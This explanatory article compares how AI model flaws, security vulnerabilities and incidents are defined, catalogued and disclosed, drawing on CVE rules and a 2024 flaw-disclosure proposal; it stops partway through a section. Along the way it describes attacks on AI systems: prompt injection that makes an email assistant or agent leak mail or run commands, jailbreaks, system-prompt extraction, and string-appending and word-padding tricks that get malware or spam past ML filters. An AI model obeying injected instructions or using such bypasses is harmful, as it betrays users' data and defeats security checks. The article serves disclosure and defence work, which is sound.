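# AI model flaws, security vulnerabilities and incidents: how the three are told apart

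## What the terms mean and four examples to test them on

Researchers, companies and regulators use the terms "flaw", "vulnerability" and "incident" for things that go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's security. An incident is an event that has already happened, usually one that harmed somebody. A flaw, as some AI researchers now use the word, is model behavior that departs from what the system's developer intends or permits, even if it involves no security breach and harms nobody.

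"Vulnerability" and "incident" come from computer security, which has had decades to build procedures around them. "Flaw" is a newer term. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that many of the problems people find in AI models, such as biased output, do not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability, and that the people who find them have no settled way to report them. They proposed calling such problems "flaws". Another group of researchers offered a different definition of the term in 2025.

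### What computer security protects

Information security protects three properties, which *Title 44* of the U.S. Code defines for federal agencies. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see information. A clinic loses it when a stranger reads the patient files. Integrity means that nobody can improperly alter or destroy information. A thief who changes the bank account number on a supplier's invoice damages integrity, even without reading anything secret. Availability means that people can reach information when they need it. An attacker who floods a hospital's booking site with traffic until patients cannot load it damages availability, even though every record stays private and correct.

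A vulnerability gives an attacker a way to cause such a loss. *Vulnerability*, a guide from CERT/CC, describes it as an undesirable feature of software or hardware that lets an attacker do things they otherwise couldn't. CERT/CC is a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software weaknesses.

A vulnerability differs from an ordinary bug in that an attacker gains something by exploiting it, and experts can disagree about whether there is any gain. Jacobs (2026), in *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis*, describes a disputed case in cURL, a program for transferring data. One of its command-line options mishandles very large numbers, and in principle an attacker could use this error to run commands on the machine. But an attacker who can type that option can already run commands there, and so gains nothing. cURL's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, agreed that it was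 a bug but denied that it was a security problem. Jacobs and a collaborator, Art Manion, collected 29 definitions of "vulnerability" and found that they generally don't settle cases like this one.

Security specialists also use "flaw" loosely. In 2021, the glossary in the CVE Program's *Terminology* defined a vulnerability as a kind of flaw. This is roughly the reverse of the distinction AI researchers now want to draw.

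### How people report and catalog vulnerabilities

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a weakness reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor confirms it and prepares a fix, and the two agree on a date for publication. Other parties often take part, including companies whose products contain the faulty component. The waiting time varies, but 90 days is a common standard. For example, Cattell and colleagues recount that researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing.

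Vendors and finders disagree about when to publish a vulnerability. Vendors call it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders say the same of leaving a known weakness unfixed. Because each side claims the word "responsible", CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises against the older name, "responsible disclosure".

A public vulnerability usually needs a shared name so that vendors, customers and researchers can be sure they are discussing the same weakness. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each one a catalog number, such as CVE-2020-19909 for the cURL case. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, each within a scope that the program has approved. Many of them are vendors who number the weaknesses in their own products. The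 program defines a vulnerability in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The catalog gained 48,171 entries in 2025, and Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

A bug bounty is a program in which a company pays outsiders for reporting bugs. Each program has a scope document that states which findings the company will accept. The company can choose its own criteria, whereas the CVE Program applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

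### Conditions and events

Jacobs compares a vulnerability to the brittleness of glass. A pane is liable to shatter under the right blow, even if no one ever strikes it. A vulnerability is likewise a condition of the system that exists before any attack, even if none ever comes. A flaw is also a condition of the system, and a hazard usually is too. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. An incident is an event, like the pane shattering.

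The difference matters in practice because one condition can contribute to thousands of incidents or to none. People can repair a condition before any incident happens, but afterward they can only limit the damage and try to prevent the next one.

*Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a May 2024 working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes actual harms, which it calls AI incidents, from potential dangers, which it calls AI hazards. Official definitions do not always separate the two this clearly. Under the U.S. Code, an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" the security of information already counts as an incident, and so does a violation of an acceptable use policy. A hazard can also be an event. techUK, a British technology trade association, quotes the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, which includes an "event, circumstance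 or series of events" that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose for a patient and the nurse notices in time, that event may be only a hazard under this kind of definition.

"Incident" is also used in two ways. Security teams typically use it for something that happens to a system, such as a break-in, while people in AI policy more often use it for something a system does to people. For example, the 2025 paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* covers safety and rights incidents that AI causes and leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, though it acknowledges that the two can be related.

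### Why machine learning strains the terms

AI software has conventional vulnerabilities too. The code libraries that developers use to build and run models have CVE entries, as other software does, and the old terms work well enough for them. Those terms are harder to apply to the behavior of the model itself.

Models are expected to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is almost useless, because its users already know that it misses some. Even thousands of missed emails may only call for more training data. A report becomes valuable when it gives an easy way to get any message past the filter. At the other extreme, some errors are so bad that a developer will not accept even one. For errors in between, someone has to judge case by case whether they belong to the normal failure rate or point to a problem that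 needs attention.

Chance complicates that judgment. A language model commonly picks each next word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to some prompt on 2 percent of runs. A tester who tries the prompt ten times will see no failures about 82 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). Another tester could run it 500 times, collect around ten failures and submit only those. The failures would be real, but the report would make the model look far worse than it is. With a conventional software weakness, an attack under given conditions usually either works or fails, and a second person can check it. Cattell and colleagues observe that models lack this clear division between exploited and unexploited states, and they want reports about models to meet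 a standard of statistical validity.

Models are also repaired differently from ordinary software, whose vendor can rewrite the faulty lines and ship a patch with a new version number. A model often has no faulty lines to rewrite, so its developer may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, though the last leaves its behavior unchanged. Most consumer models also run on the company's servers, where users cannot easily tell which version they are using. After a fix, the person who reported the problem may be unable to show that it existed, and later training can bring it back.

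### Four examples

The following cases differ in whether an attacker takes part, whether security is weakened and whether anyone has been affected yet. The first is real and the other three are hypothetical.

**Example A: invented court decisions.** In *Mata v. Avianca*, passenger Roberto Mata sued an airline, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and Mata's side filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. The court fined the lawyers. *Incident 541* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, lists Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and Mata as the people harmed.

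A second case followed within months. Michael Cohen, a former lawyer for Donald Trump, was seeking an early end to court supervision after a prison term. He gave his attorney citations from Google Bard, a chatbot, and the attorney put them in a court filing. Cohen said in a declaration that he had not known Bard could invent cases, Fortune (2023) reported. The judge declined to impose sanctions, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 623*. Such filings have continued, and Charlotin keeps a running list of them in *AI Hallucination Cases*, last updated on 17 May 2026.

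No attacker took part in either case. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) still count the lawyers, their clients and the court system as harmed. They ask whether the harm was just what the known failure rate would produce or a sign of a deeper problem that somebody should have disclosed.

**Example B: a biased ranking that nobody has used.** A company offers a model that ranks job applications. In its model card, a document describing a model's purpose, performance and limits, the company presents the model as free of demographic bias. An outside tester finds that it ranks applicants from one group below equally qualified applicants from others. No employer has used the model yet, so no one has lost a job over it. Cattell and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an independent auditor confirms that a model is unbiased and someone later discovers a bias against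 a group the auditor never examined.

**Example C: a jailbreak that nobody has acted on.** A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should make it refuse. A researcher finds one that gets a model to give instructions for something dangerous that its developer prohibits. Neither the researcher nor anyone else acts on the instructions. The example doesn't specify whether the jailbreak works once in a hundred tries or nearly every time, because some of the definitions depend on that.

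**Example D: an email assistant that leaks mail.** A user gives an AI assistant permission to read and send email. An outsider sends the user a message containing hidden text. The assistant treats the hidden text as an instruction and sends some of the user's private mail to the outsider. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. How much it matters depends on what the system can access. A simple chatbot with no such access has little to leak. Cattell and colleagues single out access to email and calendars as a reason for proper disclosure.

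### What turns on the label

The label affects who hears about the problem. A vulnerability report normally goes to the vendor's security team or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. People who found models misbehaving have mostly turned to social media, journalists and lawsuits, according to Cattell and colleagues. The AI Incident Database draws on news stories, so a problem that has not yet been in the news is unlikely to appear there.

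A finding gets a CVE identifier only if a numbering authority recognizes it as a vulnerability, and similar-looking findings about models have been treated differently. One weakness, which involved building a copycat of the model in Proofpoint's email security system, received a CVE number. CERT published a note about a weakness that the firm Skylight Cyber found in Cylance's malware detector, but that finding got no number. Payment can also depend on classification, since a company running a bounty pays only for what falls within its scope.

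Legal protection is a more serious matter for testers. Reporting through coordinated disclosure helps security researchers show good faith and avoid legal trouble. People who test models for bias or harmful output have had less protection. McGregor and colleagues want a safe harbor, meaning protection for good-faith testers, to cover independent testing of language models even where the developer has no reporting program.

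The security practice of waiting before publication is harder to apply to AI flaws. McGregor and colleagues call it an open question what a developer should disclose about flaws and when, because the same details that warn users can guide attackers. Publishing the biased ranking in example B early would let employers avoid the model, and there is no attack for anyone to copy. But publishing the jailbreak in example C could give many more people access to the dangerous instructions.

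Finally, a label can trigger a legal duty to report. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of products with digital elements must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty does not cover a vulnerability that nobody has exploited, however dangerous it is. It began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the act's full technical rules apply, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

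## The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability

The CVE Program's current rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can ...". Exploiting it must cause "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also describes a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

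The first half sets four requirements. First, there must be a product, and the catalog record must name at least one. Numbering authorities should not assign numbers to weaknesses in products that were never publicly available, so flaws in a model that a company uses only in-house will normally stay out of the catalog. Second, the product must have a weakness, such as a missing check on what users type. Third, an attacker must be able to exploit that weakness. Fourth, exploiting it must damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules list examples of such damage, including increasing the attacker's access and decreasing the target's availability. If a problem has no effect on security, numbering authorities should not treat it as a vulnerability.

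Most complaints about AI model output do not meet the last two requirements. When a model answers an ordinary question wrongly, no attacker is exploiting anything. The false answer is also not a loss of integrity, because nobody has improperly changed any data or software.

The rules don't make clear whether the second half of the definition restates the first or sets a separate test. If it is a separate test, breaking a security policy is enough by itself, so the definition would cover more. The rules' list of security impacts ends with "another violation of security policy", which favors this wider reading. Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. A user who coaxes them out has broken that policy, even if the instructions contain nothing sensitive. The policy can be implicit.

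Whether this definition covers jailbreaks depends on the word "security". A developer's ban on bomb-making instructions is a policy, but it is meant to protect the public, not the system. The CVE Program's glossary doesn't define "security policy", so numbering authorities have to decide for themselves what it covers. The 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws avoids this problem by counting violations of any policy.

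The policy wording probably comes from CERT/CC, though the rules cite no source. The older CVE definition that Cattell and colleagues quoted in 2024 mentions only the three security properties. The program's revision history lists no change to the definition after May 2024, when version 4.0.0 of the rules came out, so the wording seems to date from about then.

CERT/CC applies nearly the same test. In early 2026 it published a note about ZIP archives with malformed headers, which antivirus programs may fail to scan. It had believed that ordinary unzipping tools could still open these files, so malware could reach the user undetected. Further testing showed that an attacker would need a custom program to unpack them. CERT/CC concluded in its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) that the technique did not meaningfully violate any "implicit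 or explicit security boundaries" and so was not a vulnerability.

The rules leave much of this to judgment. Most of the tests above use the word "should", which in the CVE Program's usage marks a recommendation, not an obligation. If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, other numbering authorities should agree. If an authority cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it should assign a number anyway, so that people have a shared name for what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue.

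### Two filters that attackers could fool

The Proofpoint and Cylance cases both involve a machine-learning filter that an attacker could get past by learning how it scores its inputs. Only the Proofpoint case received a CVE number.

Proofpoint's email security product put its scores in email headers, where outsiders could collect them. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry in the U.S. National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could use these scores to build a copy of the filter. The attacker could then study the copy to learn which features earn an email a good score, and write malicious emails with those features. Cattell and colleagues describe this as the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine learning model. They also find it less clear-cut than most, since building the copy takes a very large number of scored emails.

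The official ratings classify the case as a leak. Croatia's national response team, CERT.hr, lists a partial loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability in *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), for a score of 4.3 out of 10. The score therefore covers the loss of information about Proofpoint's filter, but not the malicious emails that might get through. The U.S. database lists the weakness under "Incorrect Comparison", a category for software that compares two things wrongly. This category describes the problem poorly, which suggests that no existing category fit it well.

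Cylance's antivirus product used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found that the network relied too heavily on certain strings of text. Appending those strings to malware often made the product classify it as harmless. According to CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the researchers reported success with about 85 percent of the malicious files they tried, while Cylance's own tests found a 50 percent success rate. Even an unskilled attacker could use the method, because it did not require rewriting the malware.

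Cylance released a patch three days after the researchers published. The patch made tampering easier to detect and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC thought attackers could almost certainly still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It expected no easy solution because the weakness is common in machine learning.

Cylance called the problem a vulnerability in its statement to CERT/CC, and the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the same word in the title of its alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). But the researchers "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability", according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, so they published without contacting Cylance first.

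CERT/CC did not say why the Cylance case got no CVE number. One plausible explanation is that the two companies differed in what they could fix. Proofpoint was revealing information and could stop doing so. Cylance's problem was in the network's classifications, which a patch could improve but probably not make reliable. A more mundane explanation is that someone usually has to request a number, and the Cylance researchers did not think they had found a vulnerability.

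Under a rule that the CVE Program clarified in August 2026, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Proofpoint's leaked scores could count as a specific vulnerability in the implementation. Cylance's case is harder to decide. An 85 percent success rate with so little effort might show that the technique was fundamentally ineffective, and Cylance had called the problem a vulnerability, which other authorities should accept. But CERT/CC traced it to a weakness that such models share, which is close to what "inherently imperfect" means. A numbering authority could defend either answer today. New rules do not apply to existing records, so Proofpoint's number stands in any case.

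### Prompt injection in applications

Prompt injection is much easier for numbering authorities to judge when the application can act on the attacker's behalf. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, had a component for math questions that ran Python code. CVE Program's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) covers versions through 0.0.131, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to make the component run any code. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10, with a high impact on all three security properties. The flaw plainly meets all four requirements: it is in a product, the product runs code without adequate checks, an attacker can exploit this, and the attacker can then read, change or shut down whatever the program has access to. LangChain's developers could also fix it in ordinary code, without retraining any model.

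The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a companion list to the CVE catalog, names general types of vulnerability. Prompt injection has had its own entry, CWE-1427, since 2024. The entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, describes an application that builds its prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside input from the developer's instructions. By November 2026, 29 CVEs referred to this entry.

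One of them concerns Strands Agents Tools, a set of tools that Amazon publishes for AI agents. One tool gives an agent access to the settings of the machine it runs on and masks any secrets among them. In versions before 0.8.6, a crafted prompt could turn off the masking, which might let an outsider obtain cloud credentials and other keys in plain text. Amazon assigned the CVE number itself and published the record on 28 October 2026. It rated the effect on confidentiality as high and told users to upgrade and replace any credentials the tool could have exposed.

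Another record from October 2026 is close to example D. An attacker could plant instructions in web pages and documents read by an agent called Vibe-Trading. The agent would then run the resulting commands with full control of the machine, without needing approval. A November record is more marginal. Users of a product called REMS could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The security firm VulnCheck, which assigned the CVE number, rated the loss of confidentiality as low and the effects on integrity and availability as nil. The leaked text was useful mainly for writing better attacks.

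The guidance for CWE-1427 suggests considering a different category if the core problem is a jailbreak, or an injection through third-party material that the application should not have trusted. VulnCheck filed the Vibe-Trading case under CWE-1427 even though it is that kind of injection. The guidance also leaves open whether a jailbreak by itself is a security weakness.

### Models and the applications built on them

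The CVE Program has been discussing its position on AI since at least the spring of 2024, when board members held a workshop to sort examples of AI "vulnerabilities" (CVE Board, 2024). The board then planned a series of blog posts on which AI problems are in scope, according to its August 2024 minutes.

By October 2025, the program's AI Working Group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. It covers prompt injection and bugs in how saved models are loaded, since a model file can contain code that runs when someone opens it. According to the minutes (CVE Board, 2025), the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog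 post.

NVIDIA takes the same view. It says that in most cases a CVE for an individual model is "the wrong scope", because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load the model.

One of the CVE Program's rules supports this view up to a point. When products are vulnerable because of functionality they take from another product, each one that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number if there is a secure way to use it. Otherwise, a single number covers them all. For prompt injection, an application that has a person approve every command is arguably using its model securely, so an application without that step would be at fault and get its own number. But as the Common Weakness Enumeration entry acknowledges, a model often has no way to recognize which instructions are malicious. If no application could safely let a model read untrusted text and act on it, the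 same rule would assign the number to the model.

*Building Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2024), includes the preference for applications in its definition of an AI security vulnerability: "a flaw in an AI system" that results from an exploitable weakness and damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. The paper uses "system" rather than "model" because flaws tend to show up in the way people use a model. Its example is a model that handles several kinds of media and produces unsafe images for some prompts. The paper argues that this flaw does not become a vulnerability in an application that never uses the model to generate images.

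Under this definition, one company's product can be vulnerable while another's is not, even though both contain the same model. This helps customers who want to know whether a particular product is safe. It is less helpful to developers who release a model for anyone to download, because they cannot know what people will build with it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also stretch the idea of confidentiality in a way that has no counterpart in the CVE rules. They count it as a loss of confidentiality when a model reveals information that its documentation says it should not. This includes output that "can cause widespread damage", as long as the information is not generally available on the internet. A jailbreak would therefore be a security vulnerability if it produced secret weapon designs, but not if it produced instructions from a public website.

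Sidhpurwala and colleagues at Red Hat call everything else that goes wrong with a model's behavior a safety hazard. This category matches what Cattell and colleagues call flaws, but the OECD uses "hazard" differently, for any potential danger. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want separate procedures for security weaknesses and safety hazards, partly because the two change differently over time. A security weakness is present from the moment someone writes it into the software, but what people regard as harmful output varies between groups and shifts as society changes, so a model can become hazardous years after its release.

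This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because a change in attitudes can also create a new vulnerability under the CVE rules. For example, some older products send data without encryption, and numbering authorities may treat this as a vulnerability now that people expect better.

### AI developers as numbering authorities

OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products, which gives it considerable influence over what counts as a vulnerability in them. Its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025) treats jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses as out of scope. OpenAI calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities" but directs people who find them to other channels. Its bounty rules separately determine whether it pays for a report.

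The policy is also narrower than the CVE definition in a way unrelated to model behavior. OpenAI mainly assigns CVE numbers to weaknesses in software it distributes, such as an app that users have to update, and generally not to problems on its own servers. This exclusion matters a lot for AI products because many of them run almost entirely on the developer's servers. A flaw in such a product could let an assistant leak a user's mail, as in example D, and still receive no number.

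OpenAI's approach is practical, because customers have nothing to install once the company has repaired its servers. But it is hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's rules. Numbering authorities may not use the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence, as the only basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE ID. The rules also provide a tag for records about services that exist only on a vendor's servers, so the program evidently expects such records.

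If a weakness is already public and the vendor refuses to assign it a CVE number or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organization that supervises a group of numbering authorities. If the Root decides that the weakness is a vulnerability, it must have another authority assign the number. A researcher who published a jailbreak could try this route, though the Root would apply the same definition of a vulnerability.

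Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reported that Anthropic also became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026, the 282nd in the United States. As the title suggests, the news was mainly about AI finding weaknesses in software. All numbering authorities must apply the program's definition, so the designation does not by itself bring model behavior into the catalog.

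The ordinary rules also apply to a six-month trial for leading AI companies, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The trial is meant to handle the large number of vulnerabilities that these companies may discover. Participants must have people validate the findings and must check whether another authority is responsible for the product.

On 30 July 2026 the program held an online forum about AI, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The discussion was again about AI that finds bugs. According to the notes in CVE Program (2026), some participants had seen the number of reports grow tenfold or more. Many of the new reports were duplicates or false alarms, and some presented ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities without showing any effect on security. A few people mentioned prompt attacks and data leaks as new risks, but participants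 reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the program. Given this backlog, the program seems unlikely to start covering biased or unreliable models soon.

### The case for a narrow definition

The best reason to keep the definition narrow is that people use the catalog to fix software. As Sidhpurwala and colleagues explain, security scanners match known CVE numbers against the software an organization runs and use severity scores to rank the results, so that staff do not have to study every flaw by hand. This works well for a record like Amazon's, which lists the affected versions and the version that fixes the problem. A record for a popular model that ranks some job applicants unfairly would trigger an alert at every company that uses the model, and most of them would have no fix to install.

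People can also usually agree on whether a flaw meets a narrow definition. Two engineers can check whether a crafted prompt makes an agent print its passwords, but they may never agree on whether a ranking is unfair if they apply different standards of fairness. The CVE Program adds more than 48,000 entries a year and could not settle many disputes of that kind.

Both advantages have limits. The cURL and Cylance cases show that experts disagree about security weaknesses too, and numbering authorities should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix exists.

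The main objection to the definition is that it leaves out bias and unreliability, the kind of problem Cattell and colleagues proposed calling a "flaw". No catalog exists for these problems, so researchers who find the same bias in the same model have no common name for it, and a company about to buy the model has no standard place to look it up. Coverage may be patchy even for attacks on AI. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) examined AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether the program was ready to capture such vulnerabilities properly.

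The CVE Program could widen its definition, since it must consider whether to update its rules if people come to agree about a "Vulnerability-like" issue. Cattell and colleagues instead want a separate system for flaws, which would leave the CVE catalog as useful as it is now. The arguments for a narrow definition are good reasons to keep bias and unreliability out of that catalog, but not to leave them uncataloged. A separate system would still need its own test for what counts as a flaw, and that test would be harder to agree on.

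Of the four examples, only the email assistant in D clearly meets the CVE definition, because an attacker exploits it to read private mail. It might still not get a CVE number if it runs only on the vendor's servers. The invented court decisions in A and the biased ranking in B don't meet the definition, because no attacker exploits anything and security is intact. The jailbreak in C probably doesn't meet it either, unless a numbering authority accepts the developer's ban on dangerous instructions as a security policy.

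## The 2024 proposal to define flaws by a model's stated purpose

In their 2024 proposal for Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected model behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The vendor documents what the model is for and how well it should work, and a flaw is a departure from that documentation.

Cattell and Ghosh first set out the scheme in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* in February 2024. Kaffee joined them for later versions, and the final one appeared in October. The idea came from discussions at the first Generative Red Team, a public event for testing language models. In *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a short AI Village note, Cattell describes the scheme as the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning. A recognized flaw would get a CFE entry, as a recognized vulnerability gets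 a CVE entry.

### Intent and scope

The scheme requires the vendor to publish a model card that covers the complete system and states its intent and scope. The intent is what the system is for, expressed as a mission statement and as many precise performance measures as the vendor can give. Cattell and colleagues offer two sample mission statements. In one, the vendor of an image generator says that its pictures are safe for work, safe for children and free of demographic bias. In the other, the vendor of a malware detector says that it sorts Windows programs into malicious and benign ones, and that it counts adware as malicious. Mentioning adware settles a likely dispute in advance, since some people consider it only a nuisance.

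The measures make the mission statement testable. For example, the malware vendor could state a false positive rate of 0.001 for each customer with more than 100 endpoints. Endpoints are the computers and other devices the product protects, and a false positive is a harmless program that the model labels malicious.

Scope limits which problems people can report. The vendor uses the scope to list known problems, including some it expects to spend years fixing and others it considers unfixable. For instance, a large language model's card might include a warning that the model can produce hate speech.

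In a bug bounty, a single document usually covers both scope and intent. Cattell and colleagues separate the two because security researchers take "in scope" to mean that any vulnerability in the listed product counts, while a statement of intent can allow for some failures. The purpose of ordinary software is also easier to guess. Their example is SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a program's input. Databases exist to run such commands, so running them is a flaw only if the database has a permissions scheme that the attacker gets around. Two AI models can take the same kind of input and produce the same kind of output but have very different purposes, so the vendor has to state them.

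The card describes the whole system because vendors often combine a model with other components that make up for its weaknesses. A vendor whose language model can produce hate speech might add a filter and promise that the system does not produce it. A researcher who gets hate speech past the filter has found a flaw in the system, even though the model behaved as described in its own card.

### Why the standard differs between models

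Cattell and colleagues say their scheme differs from the CVE Program mainly because it uses each system's own card instead of a universal definition. In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) explain why the older approach suits language models poorly. A model that correctly refuses 99 percent of the prompts that could produce toxic text will still produce billions of toxic responses. If each successful prompt counted as a vulnerability, a company required to disclose vulnerabilities might have to report billions separately, even if all had the same cause.

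When the standard comes from the card, the same behavior can be a flaw in one model but not in another. Cattell and colleagues give the example of two language models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Meta published an extensive card for Llama 2. Mistral AI published a much shorter one for Mistral 7B, which it offered as a base model for other developers to adapt and build into their own systems.

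Mistral 7B could give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Llama refused to do, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). "It was not a mistake," said Arthur Mensch, a cofounder of Mistral AI. He argued that the safest approach was to build a model that could answer anything and then instruct it what not to answer, and that whoever built the application was responsible for safety. On this view, Mistral 7B was working as intended when it explained how to make a bomb. The same answer would be a flaw in a model whose vendor had promised it would refuse.

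It is less clear that Meta made such a promise. The card that accompanies Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* says that the chat versions are for assistant-like use in English and that they produced toxic text in at most 0.01 percent of responses on one benchmark. But it also warns that the model may produce "inaccurate, biased or other objectionable responses", and it mentions illegal weapons only through a policy on prohibited uses. Meta could answer a report about bomb instructions by saying that the user broke the rules and that the card had warned of objectionable output.

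The benchmark score would not help the reporter much, because it describes performance on one set of test prompts. McGregor and colleagues make a similar point about WildGuard, a model that screens prompts and responses for harmful content. A company can't tell from the model's benchmark scores whether WildGuard could replace the human moderators of an English-language social network in South Africa. To judge that, the company would need the vendor to say which uses it designed the model for and how well it expects the model to perform in them.

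### Errors and design failures

Cattell and colleagues distinguish several kinds of reports. They would send reports of weaknesses in the ordinary software around a model to the CVE Numbering Authority responsible for that software. The other kinds concern the model's own output.

A one-off error, such as a single missed spam email, is a mistake within the model's normal error rate and is hardly worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues make an exception for errors that are egregious and cause harm. They argue that when Google's image classifier labeled a Black person as a gorilla, a single occurrence was enough to justify public reporting through a coordinated process.

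A systematic error comes from a statistical bias that makes the model fail at part of its job. Suppose a spam filter learned from very little legitimate mail in Portuguese and now sends most of it to the spam folder. Each misplaced message looks like a one-off error, and the pattern only appears when someone sorts the mistakes by language. The vendor can correct the bias by changing the training data or the way it trains the model. Cattell and colleagues also put the extraction of training data from ChatGPT in this category, so users don't always run into systematic errors by accident. In that case, researchers asked the chatbot to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and it began to leak the data.

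In a design failure, someone manipulates an input to change the model's output, and better training data alone will not solve the problem. All models of a similar type share the weakness. The earliest example that Cattell and colleagues know of in a deployed product is a "Bayesian poisoning" attack on the spam filter POPFile, described on a bulletin board in 2003. Filters of this type judge a message by its words, so a spammer can offset suspicious words by adding innocent ones. Anyone could repeat the method without changing the spam's meaning. The Cylance bypass was also a design failure.

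Vendors often treat design failures as out of scope or low priority because they may have no way to fix them. Attackers may also have easier options. Cattell and colleagues mention a test in which U.S. Marines hid in a large box and got past an AI model that was monitoring camera footage.

These categories describe how a failure arises, and the card determines whether it is a flaw. A systematic error is a flaw if it contradicts the stated intent. A design failure can also be a flaw, but the vendor may have excluded it by listing it as a known problem. The scheme could therefore leave out some of the failures that are easiest to exploit. But the vendor must publish the exclusion, so a customer who reads the card will know that spammers can fool the filter.

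### From report to appeal

A user who believes they have found a flaw fills in a form about the vendor, the system and the problem. They say whether the error is one-off or systematic, explain how it contradicts the model card, and attach the inputs they used and the outputs they got. A single input-output pair is acceptable. Software could use these attachments to check automatically whether the reported problem exists.

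The vendor, or someone it authorizes, first checks whether the attached examples support the report. If a user complains that the malware detector blocks harmless programs, but the outputs show that it let them through, the vendor can reject the report on technical grounds.

If the examples do support the report, the vendor compares the report with the card. The vendor can reject it as out of scope if the card already lists the problem, or as "in-intent" if the model did what it was supposed to do. For example, a complaint that the malware detector blocked adware would be rejected as in-intent, because the sample card counts adware as malicious. If the data are flawed or incomplete, the vendor can reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data.

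Whenever the vendor rejects a report, the user can appeal to a panel of independent adjudicators. The panel can ask the vendor for data to justify the rejection. This matters most when the user's examples are biased and a representative sample would show that the model performs as promised. If the data are sensitive, the panel and the vendor decide together whether the user may see them. If the data do not refute the report, the panel can recognize the flaw, and the vendor then has to start addressing it.

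Cattell and colleagues want a panel because both critics and companies can misuse statistics, especially on political subjects. In their example, Facebook's content moderation models enforce a complicated rulebook for billions of people. A critic can easily collect bad decisions that look damning but reveal no flaw, and the public then loses trust in a system that works. Facebook could also reject a valid complaint by claiming that its error rates were normal, which outsiders couldn't verify, and a real problem would go unfixed.

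The panel has precedents in the CVE Program's Roots and in the appeal and mediation services of the bug bounty companies Bugcrowd and HackerOne. Cattell and colleagues suggest that the expert panels others have proposed for auditing AI could also hear these appeals. They expect the workload to be light, since vendors and users should settle most reports themselves.

### What data would contradict a stated error rate

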